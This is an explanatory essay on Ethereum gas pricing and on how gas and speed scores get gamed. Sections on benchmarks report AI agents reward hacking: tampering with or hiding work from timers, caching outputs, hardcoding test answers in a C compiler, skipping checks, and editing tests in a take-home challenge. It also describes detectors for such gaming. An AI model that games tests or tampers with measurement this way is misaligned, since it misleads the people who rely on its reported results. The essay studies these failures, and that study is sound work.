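Lower gas for one person can also mean more work for others. Suppose a token holder wants to sell everything but might buy the token again later. Selling the full balance sets a storage slot to zero and earns the refund of 4,800 gas. Keeping the smallest possible unit forgoes the refund, but the next purchase then updates a slot already in use for 5,000 gas instead of filling a new one for 22,100. Buterin and Swende calculate that keeping the unit saves gas on average if the chance of buying again is above 28%, but every node has to store it in the meantime.

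In the months just before EIP-3529 took effect, when the refund was 15,000, the chance had to be above 88%. Under Glamsterdam's prices, with a refund of 11,616, it would only have to be above about 12%. A newer draft of *EIP-3298* (Buterin, Swende and Brouwer, 2021) would abolish the refund in the following upgrade, after which any chance would be enough. In a forum discussion of an earlier version, a developer listed similar habits, such as storing the length of an empty list as 1 so that the slot never returns to zero.

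A project that distributes tokens can shift gas use onto the recipients. Sending tokens to 10,000 people who have none fills a new storage slot for each, which uses at least 221 million gas. In November 2026 Buterin recommended a Merkle tree, which uses less of the project's gas. The project publishes a single 32-byte fingerprint of the whole list of recipients, and each recipient then sends a transaction with a proof of being on it. For a list this long, the proof is 14 numbers of 32 bytes, or about 7,200 gas of data. With the fixed transaction charge and the new slot included, each recipient uses at least 50,300 gas.

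The project's own gas use falls to almost nothing. But if more than about 44% of the recipients claim their tokens, total gas use is higher than before. At Glamsterdam's prices, that threshold rises to about 83%, because avoiding slots for people who never claim would save much more. Somebody also has to keep the full list on an ordinary server and produce the proofs, work that uses no gas.

Refunds can also make nodes do more work than a block's gas limit is supposed to allow. *Overclocking Blocks with Gas Refunds* explains that if the transactions in a block do 45 million gas of work and earn the maximum refund, they count as only 36 million towards the limit, which leaves room for other transactions. Glamsterdam would let users keep the refund but count the full 45 million against the limit.

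The new rules could also shift costs. Some services bundle several users' operations into one transaction and bill each user by how far the gas counter moved. Glamsterdam keeps some of the gas for permanent storage in a separate reserve, which this counter doesn't show. Silva, Perez and colleagues warn that one user's storage could then draw on gas that another user's operation had returned, without appearing on either bill.

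### Does repricing close the gap?

The Ethereum Foundation's slides *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026) present the changes as a repair, in which measurement can correct operations that use too much or too little gas. Earlier repricings support this view for the largest errors. EIP-150 made the EXTCODESIZE attack 35 times more expensive, and EIP-3529 made gas tokens worthless. Glamsterdam would also remove an inconsistency in the price of permanent storage, since a byte of new data now uses about 200 gas as code and 313 in a storage slot.

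The same record can also be used to argue that repricing only moves the gap between gas prices and actual resource use. Developers raised the price of reading an account's balance in 2016, 2019 and 2021, and they plan to raise it again, because the lookup gets slower as the stored data grows. They have already begun to revise a price that isn't live yet. In August 2026, *EIP-8368* (Silva, 2026) included a placeholder for a new figure to replace the 1,530 gas per byte, because the block gas limit may soon pass the 150 million used to calculate it.

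Network use also changes. Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, sampled 3,000 blocks a day throughout 2025 on Ethereum and on Base, a cheaper network built on top of it. Writing to storage took 34.9% of the gas for execution on Ethereum, while the largest shares on Base included reading from storage, at 29.2%, and computing, at 24.3%. As Ethereum's block limit doubled, gas use there shifted towards computing. A target for storage growth that assumes one pattern of use may therefore be missed if the pattern changes. In the forum discussion of *EIP-8037*, one participant points out that nobody knows how far higher prices will reduce demand for storage. Another notes that producing a block every 8 seconds instead of every 12 would allow 50% more growth at the same price. One rival Ethereum Improvement Proposal would avoid fixed figures by adjusting the storage price after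 every block to hold growth at 250 MiB a day.

Glamsterdam would also introduce at least one new pricing error. Some contracts exist only during a single transaction and leave nothing on disk, but the current draft would charge them the full amount of gas for permanent storage. The developer Milonite counted about 2,100 of these contracts a day and estimated that their transactions could use 1.6 to 2.8 times as much gas as they do now.

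No single list of gas prices can suit every machine. Some networks now use specialised computers to produce a mathematical proof that a block is correct, so that others needn't run it again. Buterin's *EIP-7667* (2024) argues that hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints, have gas prices that suit ordinary processors but are far too low for the work they give these specialised computers. The Merkle proofs that save a project gas consist largely of such hashing.

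*Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, sensibly recommends treating gas prices as measurements that need regular updating. Repricing has repeatedly removed errors large enough for an attacker to exploit, but much smaller errors can mislead an optimiser seeking savings of a few per cent. A rewrite that avoids filling a storage slot almost certainly saves the network work under any of these price lists. If a rewrite only swaps one sequence of arithmetic for another, the gas saved is weak evidence of less work until somebody also measures the running time.

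## Scores that depend on which runs are counted

Even if every gas price matched the work behind it, a gas score would describe only the calls on its list. Suppose a list makes $N$ calls for each deployment, and a share $w_j$ of them go to function $j$. A rewrite then changes the score by

$$\Delta S = \Delta D + N \sum_j w_j\, \Delta R_j$$

where $\Delta D$ is the change in deployment gas and $\Delta R_j$ is the change in the average gas for a call to function $j$. The same formula gives the change in real gas use once one puts in the real number of calls and the real shares. A correct rewrite can therefore improve the score and still make the contract use more gas in practice.

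### Longer code or cheaper calls

Developers face this problem even without trying to game the score whenever extra code reduces the gas used per call. At 200 gas per byte, a contract that is 500 bytes longer uses 100,000 more gas to deploy. If the longer version saves 40 gas per call, it recovers this after 2,500 calls. The extra bytes also use up to 8,000 gas as transaction data, which raises the break-even point to as many as 2,700 calls.

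| Calls counted | Change in total gas from choosing the longer version |
|---|---|
| 1 | +107,960 |
| 200 | +100,000 |
| 2,700 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −292,000 |
| 1,000,000 | −39,892,000 |

Both versions are sound, and whoever sets the number of scored calls decides which one wins.

Solidity's compiler has an explicit setting for this choice, called `--optimize-runs`. The compiler's manual, *The Optimizer*, defines it as a rough estimate of how often each opcode will run over the contract's lifetime. People often mistake it for the number of times the optimiser goes over the code. A setting of 1 produces short code that uses a lot of gas per call, while higher settings, up to about 4.3 billion, produce longer code that uses less. When deciding whether to copy a small function into the places that use it, the compiler considers this setting along with the function's size and the number of places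 that refer to it.

The default is 200, and at that setting the longer version in the table uses more gas in total than the short one. Foundry, a toolkit for Solidity developers, suggests considering a higher setting for production and gives 1,000,000 as its example. The longer version scores much better at that setting, but if the contract then receives only 1,000 calls, it uses 68,000 gas more than the short version would have.

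The whole contract also has to use a single setting. If a contract receives 100,000 calls and one in fifty goes to a particular function, that function runs only 2,000 times. Adding 500 bytes of code to save 40 gas per call in that function uses more gas than it saves, but the same change in a function that every call uses would save many times more gas than it uses.

Published scores differ widely in the number of calls they assume. GasAgent's headline figure counts only deployment gas, which is equivalent to assuming that the contract is never called. ETH Techtree, a Solidity contest that the developer collective BuidlGuidl launched in July 2026, is at the other extreme. It counts only runtime gas, according to *4 Battle-Tested Techniques for Runtime Gas Optimization in Defi Contracts*, whose author came third. With this score, adding 500 bytes to save 1 gas per call is always an improvement.

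Paradigm's contest lies between these extremes and fixes the number of calls per deployment for a season. It sets no separate size limit and only flags compiled contracts longer than 24,576 bytes, the most that Ethereum's main network accepts. If there are enough calls per deployment, a compiler could improve its score by producing a contract too large to deploy there.

Glamsterdam's prices would raise the break-even point from 2,700 calls to about 19,300. The Block reports that developers reached rough consensus in late November 2026 to ship the higher storage prices without further changes, despite concerns about their effect on existing contracts.

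### The mix of calls

The shares $w_j$ matter as much as the number of calls. Function order is a small example. Solidity's compiler sorts a contract's functions by four-byte identifiers derived from their names and argument types, so a programmer can move a function up the list by renaming it. The compiler can also split a long list so that each call skips part of it. In *solc_runs_dispatcher*, Laugharne (2023) generated contracts with 4 to 15 functions to study how the number of comparisons depends on the number of functions and the runs setting.

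Take ten functions in a single list, at 22 gas per comparison. Moving the last function to the front saves 198 gas on each call to it and adds 22 to each call to the other nine. If a share $w$ of calls go to the moved function, the average change per call is

$$22(1-w) - 198w = 22 - 220w$$

Users as a whole gain only if more than 10% of their calls go to that function. If half the scored calls go to it but only 2% of real calls do, the score improves by 88 gas per call, while real calls use about 18 more gas on average. This is an empty saving in which a few users gain at the expense of the rest.

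Repeated storage access can have a much larger effect. Since only a slot's first read in a transaction uses 2,100 gas instead of 100, it matters whether a test makes its calls in one transaction or in many. Suppose a function can either compute a value each time, for 600 gas, or read a stored copy of it:

| 100 calls | Computing the value | Reading a stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| All in one transaction | 60,000 | 12,000 |
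| Each in its own transaction | 60,000 | 210,000 |

In a test that makes all its calls in one transaction, the stored copy would appear to cut this part of the gas by 80%. Users who each send their own transaction would pay for three and a half times as much. The starting state can also distort the score. A list of token transfers between existing holders never fills an empty slot, so it leaves out the kind of transfer that uses the most gas.

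The mix also affects how much gas a contract appears to save by postponing work. Updating every member's balance at each payout uses about 5,000 gas per member. *4 Battle-Tested Techniques* recommends updating one running total instead and calculating a member's share when that member next makes a claim. Each claim then needs roughly 7,100 more gas to read the total and record how much the member has already received, so in a large group the running total uses less gas if members typically let two or more payouts go by between claims. This is often a real saving, but a list of ten payouts and no claims would exaggerate it by leaving out the extra gas for claims.

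### Shortcuts for the scored inputs

So far the optimiser has needed only a rough idea of the scored calls, but if it knows the exact inputs, it can store the answers in advance. Suppose a function uses 5,000 gas to compute its answer, and the list contains 100 calls to it that use only ten different inputs. A programmer can put ten comparisons at the start of the function, each returning a stored answer if the input matches. The scored calls then use a little over 120 gas on average, and the score improves by about 488,000 gas, minus some tens of thousands for deploying the extra code.

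Every other input now uses 5,220 gas instead of 5,000. The function still returns the right answer for every input, so it would pass even a perfect equivalence check. If people seldom send those ten inputs, the saving has little practical value. If the programmer also deletes the original calculation, the contract becomes shorter and the score improves again, but the program no longer works for the other inputs.

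Many entries in a contest called "I Am The Optimizor" returned fixed answers even though the contest used a natural defence, drawing the inputs at random each time.

### "I Am The Optimizor"

A developer known as 0xBeans set up the contest on Ethereum. *Zero Gas Wasted*, by the engineers at the investment firm a16z crypto who won it, describes the rules and their entry. The prize was a single digital collectible, which passed to whoever submitted a contract with a lower score than the holder's. Sixteen entrants had held it by the time the engineers wrote their account.

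The task was a version of 3Sum, a standard programming interview exercise. The contest gave each contract a random list of ten numbers and a target, and the contract had to return the positions of three different numbers that add up to the target. Before that, the contest called the contract's `owner` function, which had to return the address of the person making the attempt.

The score was the gas used to solve the puzzle plus the length of the bytecode in bytes. Multiplying this score by 200 gives the gas for storing the code, at 200 gas per byte, plus the gas for 200 calls, so the contest ranked contracts much as if each would be called 200 times. This matches the default setting of Solidity's compiler, so the balance between size and speed was reasonable and did not cause the trouble.

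Many entrants wrote contracts that returned three fixed positions instead of solving the puzzle. They resubmitted these for every new block until the random target happened to match. They sent the attempts through Flashbots, a service that passes transactions to the people who assemble blocks. By default, Flashbots leaves out transactions that would fail, so wrong guesses never reached the chain.

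There are 120 ways to choose three positions out of ten. If every puzzle has a solution and the contest treats all positions alike, a fixed answer is right at least once in 120 attempts on average. With a new block every 12 seconds, the average wait for a correct answer is 24 minutes at most. Contracts that return a fixed answer are broken programs, since they get nearly every puzzle wrong. The contest could have made luck much less useful by requiring the same contract to solve three independent puzzles in one transaction, which would have raised the average wait to as much as 240 days.

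Other entrants found a way to avoid checking which function the contest had called. A request for `owner` contains only the four bytes that identify the function, while a request for a solution also contains the numbers. A contract that reads the data at byte 36 therefore gets zero for `owner` and the second number on the list for a solution. The same instructions can then do something different for each function without any comparison or jump. In an ordinary contract, this would save gas, but the contract would also respond to requests for functions it doesn't have, and its code would be very hard to follow.

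The a16z crypto engineers began with the best contract at the time, which contained an instruction to put the number 324 on the stack. This instruction uses 3 gas and three bytes, for six points. The opcode COINBASE uses 2 gas and one byte, for three points. It puts on the stack the address that receives the current block's tips, which normally belongs to the block's builder, who chooses and orders the transactions. An entrant who could make that address equal 324 would save three points.

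Sending transactions to a builder wasn't enough for this, so the engineers ran their own builder. They planned to set the tip address to 324, which nobody controls, and pay the validator (the operator whose turn it was to propose a block) out of their own funds. The contract would use 1 gas less and be two bytes shorter, but all the block's tips would be lost, and they would be worth far more than this saving. The contract also wouldn't work in any block that someone else had built.

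Rivals submitted a better contract before the engineers could use the plan, so they extended it. Their winning entry was ten bytes long. It took its data from the gas price, the tip address and the sender's address, all of which they controlled. When the contest asked for a solution, the contract ran as follows:

| Opcode | Effect | Points |
|---|---|---|
| GASPRICE | puts the gas price on the stack | 3 |
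| COINBASE | adds the tip address, set to 36 | 3 |
| ORIGIN | adds the sender's address | 3 |
| COINBASE | adds 36 again | 3 |
| CALLDATALOAD | replaces 36 with the second number on the list | 4 |
| MSTORE | writes the sender's address to memory, which makes the first answer 6 | 4 |
| MSTORE | writes the gas price to memory, which makes the second answer 9 | 4 |
| MSIZE | adds 96, the length of the reply | 3 |
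| CALLVALUE | adds 0, the place in memory where the reply starts | 3 |
| RETURN | returns 6, 9 and 0 | 1 |
| | charge for using 96 bytes of memory | 9 |
| **Total** | before any overhead in the contest's measurement | **40** |

The engineers had to pay exactly $9 \times 2^{32}$ of ether's smallest units per unit of gas, or about 38.65 gwei, to put a 9 in the right place, regardless of the going rate. They also needed a sender's address that began with a 6 followed by a long run of zeros. They made one with Profanity, an address generator so insecure that they invited readers to work out the private key. The gas score didn't include the price they paid or the weakness of the key.

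They still needed luck, because the second number on the list had to be exactly 19 for the 6 to land in the right place. The numbers at positions 6, 9 and 0 also had to add up to the target. In the winning block they were 12, 15 and 26, and the target was 53. The contract never read the target, so the program is broken, and its gas saving is meaningless.

The engineers argue that no practical entry could beat theirs under the rules as they stood. Any reply has to contain three different positions, and the contract has to distinguish the two function calls. They conclude that this needs at least two writes to memory, six values placed on the stack, one opcode to tell the calls apart, and one to return the result. Their entry has exactly these, and uses the opcodes that need the least gas for each job. They admit this isn't a formal proof.

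But their list of requirements doesn't include adding up to the target, which they left to chance. The argument therefore concerns the way to pass the contest with the least gas, and a contract that actually solved 3Sum would score much worse. Just reading ten numbers and a target one at a time uses about 100 points, before any addition. The winners published their trick, and the contest is an unusually clear case of adversarial Goodhart. But the entrants were playing a game, so it is little evidence of how often developers game gas scores in ordinary work.

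### What Optimizor Club changed

Optimizor Club, a later project, publishes gas-golf challenges on Ethereum and issues a new collectible each time somebody beats the best solution. Contestants must first submit a hash of their solution, which commits them to the code without revealing it. This prevents rivals from copying an entry that is waiting to get into a block, and contestants from writing a new contract after seeing the inputs.

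They must then wait at least 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, before challenging the leader. The contest generates its inputs from prevrandao, a random value that Ethereum's validators produce together and that changes from block to block. When a contestant submits the hash, nobody knows what this value will be 64 blocks later, so the contestant can't fit the code to it. Block builders also can't choose the value freely, although they can choose the tip address.

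Validators have some influence over prevrandao. *Native Randomness Sourcing with Looser Guarantees*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, explains that a validator can choose between two values by publishing its block or skipping it. With three turns in a row, it can choose among eight. The post estimates that each skipped block loses the validator about 0.05 ether in rewards. The proposal that introduced prevrandao recommends waiting at least four epochs, or about 25 minutes, when large sums are at stake. Optimizor Club's wait is half as long, which is probably enough for a contest whose prize is a collectible.

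The hash and the wait protect against retries only if the answer is hard to guess. Otherwise, a contestant could commit to a contract that always returns the same answer, wait 64 blocks, and then try it in one block after another until the inputs make that answer correct. This would soon work for the 3Sum puzzle, which has only 120 possible answers, but it would have almost no chance if the answer were a large number that depended on all the inputs.

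Optimizor Club also uses a purity checker, which rejects contracts that rely on anything other than their inputs. This rules out the method that a16z crypto used, because the gas price, the tip address and the sender's address aren't part of the puzzle. Sigma Prime's *evm purity* describes such a checker, which reads through the bytecode from the first byte and looks up each opcode in a table. Checking the bytecode is more reliable than checking the source, because compilation can change what a program does in unexpected ways. It also lets one contract check another on the chain.

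The checker has to distinguish instructions from data. The byte 65 is the opcode COINBASE if it stands alone, but after an instruction that pushes a one-byte number it is the number 65. *puretea* (axic, 2022) is an experimental checker of this kind that lets a contest specify exactly which opcodes to allow. It rejects code that ends partway through a pushed number, which the EVM would accept.

A purity checker does not catch fixed answers, because a contract that always returns 6, 9 and 0 reads nothing and is therefore pure. A ban on outside information would also exclude many useful contracts, including the shop contract, whose guard has to check who is calling.

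Optimizor Club describes its ranking in terms of gas alone, whereas the earlier contest also counted code length. If length no longer matters, a contestant can add a large table of partial results to save 1 gas per call. That makes sense for a contract that receives millions of calls, but not for most others.

Random inputs can also be a poor sample of the inputs people use. Suppose a task asks for the square root of a random 256-bit number. The chance of drawing a number below $2^{192}$ is 1 in $2^{64}$, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. A contract could save gas by leaving out the steps that handle these smaller numbers and still almost certainly pass every test in the contest. But the total supply of ether, counted in its smallest unit, is far below $2^{192}$, so the contract could give wrong answers for every amount of ether that anyone owns.

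## Evidence from benchmarks that score programs on speed

People have gamed gas contests openly, but nobody seems to have counted how often AI agents do the same. The closest case involving smart contracts comes from *CyberChainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find, exploit and repair flaws in real contracts. An early version of its exploit task gave 0.3 points for any code that compiled, so agents submitted empty contracts and collected the points.

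Benchmarks that score programs on speed offer much more evidence. Like a gas contest with a correctness check, they require a program to pass some tests and then rank it by a single number.

### SPEC's ruling on Intel's compiler

Engineers tuned programs to benchmarks long before AI agents did. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes SPEC CPU 2017, a set of 43 programs that manufacturers use to compare processors. Manufacturers normally can't change the programs, but they choose the compiler, so they can raise their scores by using a better one.

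In February 2024 SPEC ruled against an optimisation in Intel's compiler that sped up one of the benchmark programs, which converts XML documents. SPEC added a note to the affected results, including one from March 2023. According to the note, the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" for a change that would help few other programs. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 2,600 results now carry this note. SPEC left the old results in its database for historical reference and stopped publishing new ones that use the optimisation. Slashdot's *Intel Accused of Inflating Over 2,600 CPU Benchmark Results* relays a report that SPEC invalidated the old results, which is a stronger claim than the note supports.

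The optimisation broke SPEC's run rules (2020), which require an optimisation to improve performance for "a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites" and the vendor to recommend it for such a class. SPEC didn't accuse the compiler of producing wrong answers, and the program did run faster, so an equivalence check would have let the optimisation through. SPEC admits that it is sometimes hard to tell a general optimisation that happens to help its benchmarks from one that targets them. The same problem could arise with a gas compiler whose developers know which contracts count towards the score.

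### Patches that pass the tests

GSO, short for General Software Optimization, asks AI models to speed up real codebases. A model solves a task if its patch passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the speed-up that a human expert achieved. Shetty and Jain (2025) noticed that some passing patches made the tests run faster without improving the software, so they built a detector:

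1. For each patch that passes, the detector collects the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short written rubric that separates improvement from gaming.
2. GPT-5 reads this file several times independently, and each time gives a verdict with reasons.
3. The majority verdict becomes the label, and the share of votes behind it serves as a measure of confidence.

Shetty and Jain report that on average 30% of a model's attempts were hacks, but this figure includes patches that failed the correctness tests. Hacks that passed the tests made up 18% of attempts on average, and up to 30% for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. The models tested date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

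One of o3's patches made the benchmark load a different copy of the library, so the timer never measured the code that o3 was supposed to improve. Two other cases are closer to what happens with gas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up a check that a list of row numbers was consecutive. Its version looked only at the first, middle and last numbers, so it accepted the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 and returned row 3 instead of row 7. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, and a random list almost never passes the shorter check. A Gemini model made a data-handling library faster by deleting a registration step, after which programs could no longer save certain objects, but no test tried to save one. Deleting that step is the same kind of omission as the missing `updatePrices` call, which also causes damage in a later step.

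Most of these tricks are too crude to reach 95% of an expert's speed-up. At that threshold, hacks fall to between 1% and 5% of attempts, but their share of the successes matters more. If 10% of attempts reach the threshold and 3% of attempts are hacks that reach it, 30% of the apparent successes are hacks, the same pattern as in the worked example of gas rewrites. In GSO, removing the hacks moved o3 from second place to sixth.

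### What agents do when speed is the reward

GPU kernels are small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in AI models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model to write faster ones by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward was the speed-up over a reference program:

$$r = \frac{t_{\text{reference}}}{t_{\text{new}}}$$

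The training used 250 tasks from a benchmark called KernelBench. Li and colleagues describe four ways in which the reward rose without a real gain:

- Some programs ran their work in a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer didn't watch. Of the 250 programs, 82 (32.8%) did this, which produced an apparent overall speed-up of 18 times.
- Others returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check looked at the answer, after the timer had stopped.
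- Some made the problem smaller, for instance by processing fewer items at once.
- Others stored an earlier answer and returned it for new data at the same memory address. The answer was wrong, but occasionally close enough to pass.

Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt weren't enough to stop the timer trick, so they changed the timer to wait for all the work to finish. They now report an average speed-up of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42 times.

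Some very large gains were real. In one task, the reference program multiplied a full matrix by one that was zero except on its diagonal. The new program skipped the multiplications by zero and ran 64 times faster. Neither doing less work nor a sudden jump in the score therefore proves gaming.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) recorded a wider range of exploits in *SOL-ExecBench*. Their benchmark, built at the chipmaker NVIDIA, contains 235 kernel problems and compares each program's running time with the theoretical minimum for the hardware. They used a team of AI agents to write strong solutions as baselines for later entries, and rejected 589 (14.5%) of the agents' submissions for gaming. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that each submission counts once.

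| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Tampering with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work where the timer doesn't look | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Others | 29 | 0.7% |

The most common exploit, lowering numerical precision, is also the least clear-cut. Lin and colleagues allow it if the input and output formats stay the same and the answer stays within a tight tolerance, because some problems don't need full precision.

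They also found almost no correlation (0.10) between a program's speed-up over the reference and how close it comes to the theoretical minimum, because a slow reference makes a large speed-up easy. The percentage of gas saved has the same weakness when the original contract is wasteful, as RAGas's test contracts deliberately were.

### Gains that appear only in the public score

Agents can also improve a score honestly and still achieve nothing useful. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures how often this happens by giving each task two scores. The agent tries to raise a public score over 100 steps, while the researchers keep a more realistic score hidden from it. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, and Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint it as an appendix to their later paper, *SpecBench*.

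| Tasks | Public score | Private score | Runs that gained only in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 GPU kernels from KernelBench | Speed of the kernel alone | Training speed of a whole AI model that uses the kernel | 73.8% |
| 10 problems such as scheduling and packing, from ALE-Bench | Results on a few test cases | Results on the full hidden set | 46.8% |

On the kernels, longer searches widened the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. This is consistent with the agents finding most of the real improvements early and then increasingly finding changes that helped only the public score.

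Zhao and colleagues call every such run reward hacking, which is too broad a use of the term. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of a model's training time and an agent makes it 1.5 times faster. Training time falls by only 0.67%, which ordinary variation between runs could hide even though the kernel is a real improvement. On the second set of tasks, choosing the best of many programs on a few test cases favours programs that happen to do well on those cases. This is regressional Goodhart, and it can occur without any cheating. The percentages are better read as the chance that a public gain fails to carry over.

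Other studies also find that kernel speedups often disappear in use. *LLM4LLM* (2026) describes kernels that were faster in isolation but slowed down or crashed the full model. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, put generated kernels into the AI frameworks they were meant for. The models that wrote the kernels completed only 18.71% of the tasks on average, and the overall speed hardly changed.

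The main study in *SpecBench* scores programs on tests passed instead of speed, but it includes an extreme case of storing answers. An agent asked to write a C compiler ran the public test programs through an existing compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the public tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the public tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table because it had the higher public score.

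Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that had already passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. On the hidden tests, the compiler handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined several features, but it also accepted many invalid programs that it should have rejected. The suite used during development had tested only valid programs. A gas score based only on the owner's calls to the shop contract likewise leaves out calls that the contract should reject.

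### What carries over to gas

Gas is an exact count, so one run is enough to read it. Li and colleagues needed up to 30 minutes of repeated runs to get one reliable speed reading, and still saw occasional false jumps. Gas scoring also has no clock to stop early and no second processor on which to hide work. In *SOL-ExecBench*, tampering with the timer and hiding work from it account for 234 of the 589 rejections, or 40%, and neither would lower the gas that Ethereum charges.

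Most of the other exploits have a counterpart:

| Exploit in a speed benchmark | Does it work on a gas score? |
|---|---|
| Tampering with the timer | Only if the contestant can change the program that counts the gas |
| Hiding work from the timer | No, because the EVM charges for every instruction in the call |
| Postponing work until the timer stops | Yes, if a later call does the work and the score leaves that call out |
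| Using less precise numbers | Only if the task accepts approximate answers |
| Storing answers | Yes, if the scored inputs are known or repeated |
| Leaving out work | Yes, if no test needs the missing part |
| Fitting a compiler to the scored programs | Yes, if its developers know which programs count |

Lost precision is less of a problem for gas than for GPU kernels. The EVM works with whole numbers, so a test can require exactly the same answer. A task that asks for an approximate logarithm would bring the problem back, since a contract could save gas by using all the permitted error.

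The first row of the table is about a programming test that Anthropic used to give job applicants, in which they had to make a program finish in as few clock cycles as possible. As Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* explains, the processor is simulated, so the cycle count is exact and repeatable, much like gas. Anthropic released the test to the public in January 2026. According to Anthropic, every entry below 1,300 cycles on the first day was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier.

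An agent can therefore game even an exact count if it can edit the rest of the test. Nobody can change Ethereum's gas counter in a contest run on the chain, but developers usually measure gas on their own computers with a test suite. An agent that can edit the suite could lower the count by shortening the list of calls or changing the starting state.

Agents can also look up a solution instead of working one out. Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix for 63% of the problems it solved in a bug-fixing benchmark. Deployed contracts are public, so a gas optimiser with internet access could copy a version that uses less gas and was written by somebody else. The saving would be real, but the score would no longer measure how good the optimiser is.

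None of these percentages estimates how often a gas optimiser would cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling rates of reward hacking that come from different mechanisms. The 32.8% in *CUDA-L1* is a share of tasks after training on a faulty timer, the 14.5% in *SOL-ExecBench* is a share of submissions, and GSO's 18% is an average share of attempts by several models.

The survey cites one comparison relevant to training with a gas reward. On a benchmark of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, and a version trained further with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one model family on one benchmark, but it agrees with what Li and colleagues saw. An agent rewarded for low gas, like the one that assembles derivatives contracts from snippets, probably needs closer checking than a model that only receives a prompt.

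### How reliable the detectors are

Most of these rates depend partly on a language model's judgement of what counts as gaming. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on how good such judgements are. The researchers asked 13 AI agents to build prediction programs for 34 tasks, while a simulated user kept demanding a better public score. The agents' files included the answers to the public test. GPT-5.4 judged that agents had used those answers improperly in 403 of 1,326 runs, although the paper's conclusion gives the number as 462.

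Four people then labelled a random sample of rounds from these runs. GPT-5.4 agreed with their majority label on 197 of 214 rounds, or 92.1%. It missed 15 cases of gaming and raised two false alarms, so it probably undercounts gaming. The human labels were also imperfect, as agreement between the four people was 0.754 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

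False alarms could still add up, because a single flagged round flags the whole run. A false-alarm rate of 1% per round would wrongly flag about a quarter of clean 30-round runs. The real rate seems to be much lower, since none of the 102 runs by one weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, was flagged.

GPT-5.4 was also one of the agents under test, so it could have been lenient towards its own runs. It flagged 97.1% of them, which shows no obvious sign of leniency. In GSO, GPT-5 is likewise both a tested agent and a judge.

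Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of GSO's detected hacks by hand. This helps remove false alarms, but to find missed hacks, someone has to read patches that the detector accepted. Lin and colleagues combine a language model with automatic checks while the program runs, and a person reviews only the submissions that are about to become a new baseline. Because the *CUDA-L1* code was public, outside users were able to discover that some programs postponed their calculations until the correctness check.

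Asking an agent to check itself is less dependable. Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own work for signs of gaming whenever the public score improved. The share of runs that improved only the public score fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the ALE-Bench problems. Chen and colleagues had more success telling agents not to use the public answers, which cut gaming from 100% of runs to 8.3% (one run out of 12). But their instruction named the exact shortcut to avoid, and a developer can't do that for a trick nobody has found yet.

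Some cases are disputable even after a careful reading. One patch that GSO counts as a hack came from GPT-5, which had to speed up the exponential function in a numerical library. The patch stored the answer for each of the 65,536 values that a 16-bit number can take. A complete table is a legitimate optimisation, but the patch also replaced the library's function with one that lacked some of the original's features. Whether that matters depends on who uses those features.

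*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) sends such cases to human experts, and notes that a sound specialisation for one workload can be a shortcut on another. To judge a gas optimisation, a reviewer would similarly need records of actual calls as well as the code, because a contract that lists its most-used function first looks the same whether the order reflects real users or the scoring list.

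## Equivalence checks and machine-checked proofs

Gas optimisers can now check a rewrite on every input instead of a sample. The methods range from a solver that compares a few instructions at a time to a compiler with a proof about every program it accepts, and they differ in which behaviours they compare.

### Asking a solver for a cheaper sequence

Nagele and Schett's tool ebso leaves its search to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas. The formulas describe the state after each instruction by the contents of the stack and storage, the gas used so far, and whether the program has stopped with an error. For the earlier example of 3 + (0 − x), the stack and gas change like this:

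| After | Stack (top item last) | Gas used |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x | 0 |
| Push 0 | x, 0 | 3 |
| Subtract | 0 − x | 6 |
| Push 3 | 0 − x, 3 | 9 |
| Add | 3 − x | 12 |

A replacement has to use less than 12 gas and end with the same stack, storage and error status for every x. Once the solver finds "push 3, subtract", the limit drops to 6. The search stops when the solver proves that no valid replacement uses less gas or when time runs out.

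The hard part is checking equivalence for every x, because x can take $2^{256}$ values. With full-size numbers, ebso couldn't handle even a trivial three-instruction program in a reasonable time, so it first solves the problem with much smaller numbers. This can produce wrong answers that resemble gaming. The opcode NOT flips every bit, so for two-bit numbers (0 to 3) it always gives 3 − x. It looks like a good saving because it uses only 3 gas, but on the real EVM it turns 1 into $2^{256} - 2$ instead of 2. Ebso therefore uses the solver to check whether any full-size input makes the two programs behave differently, and rejects the candidate if one does.

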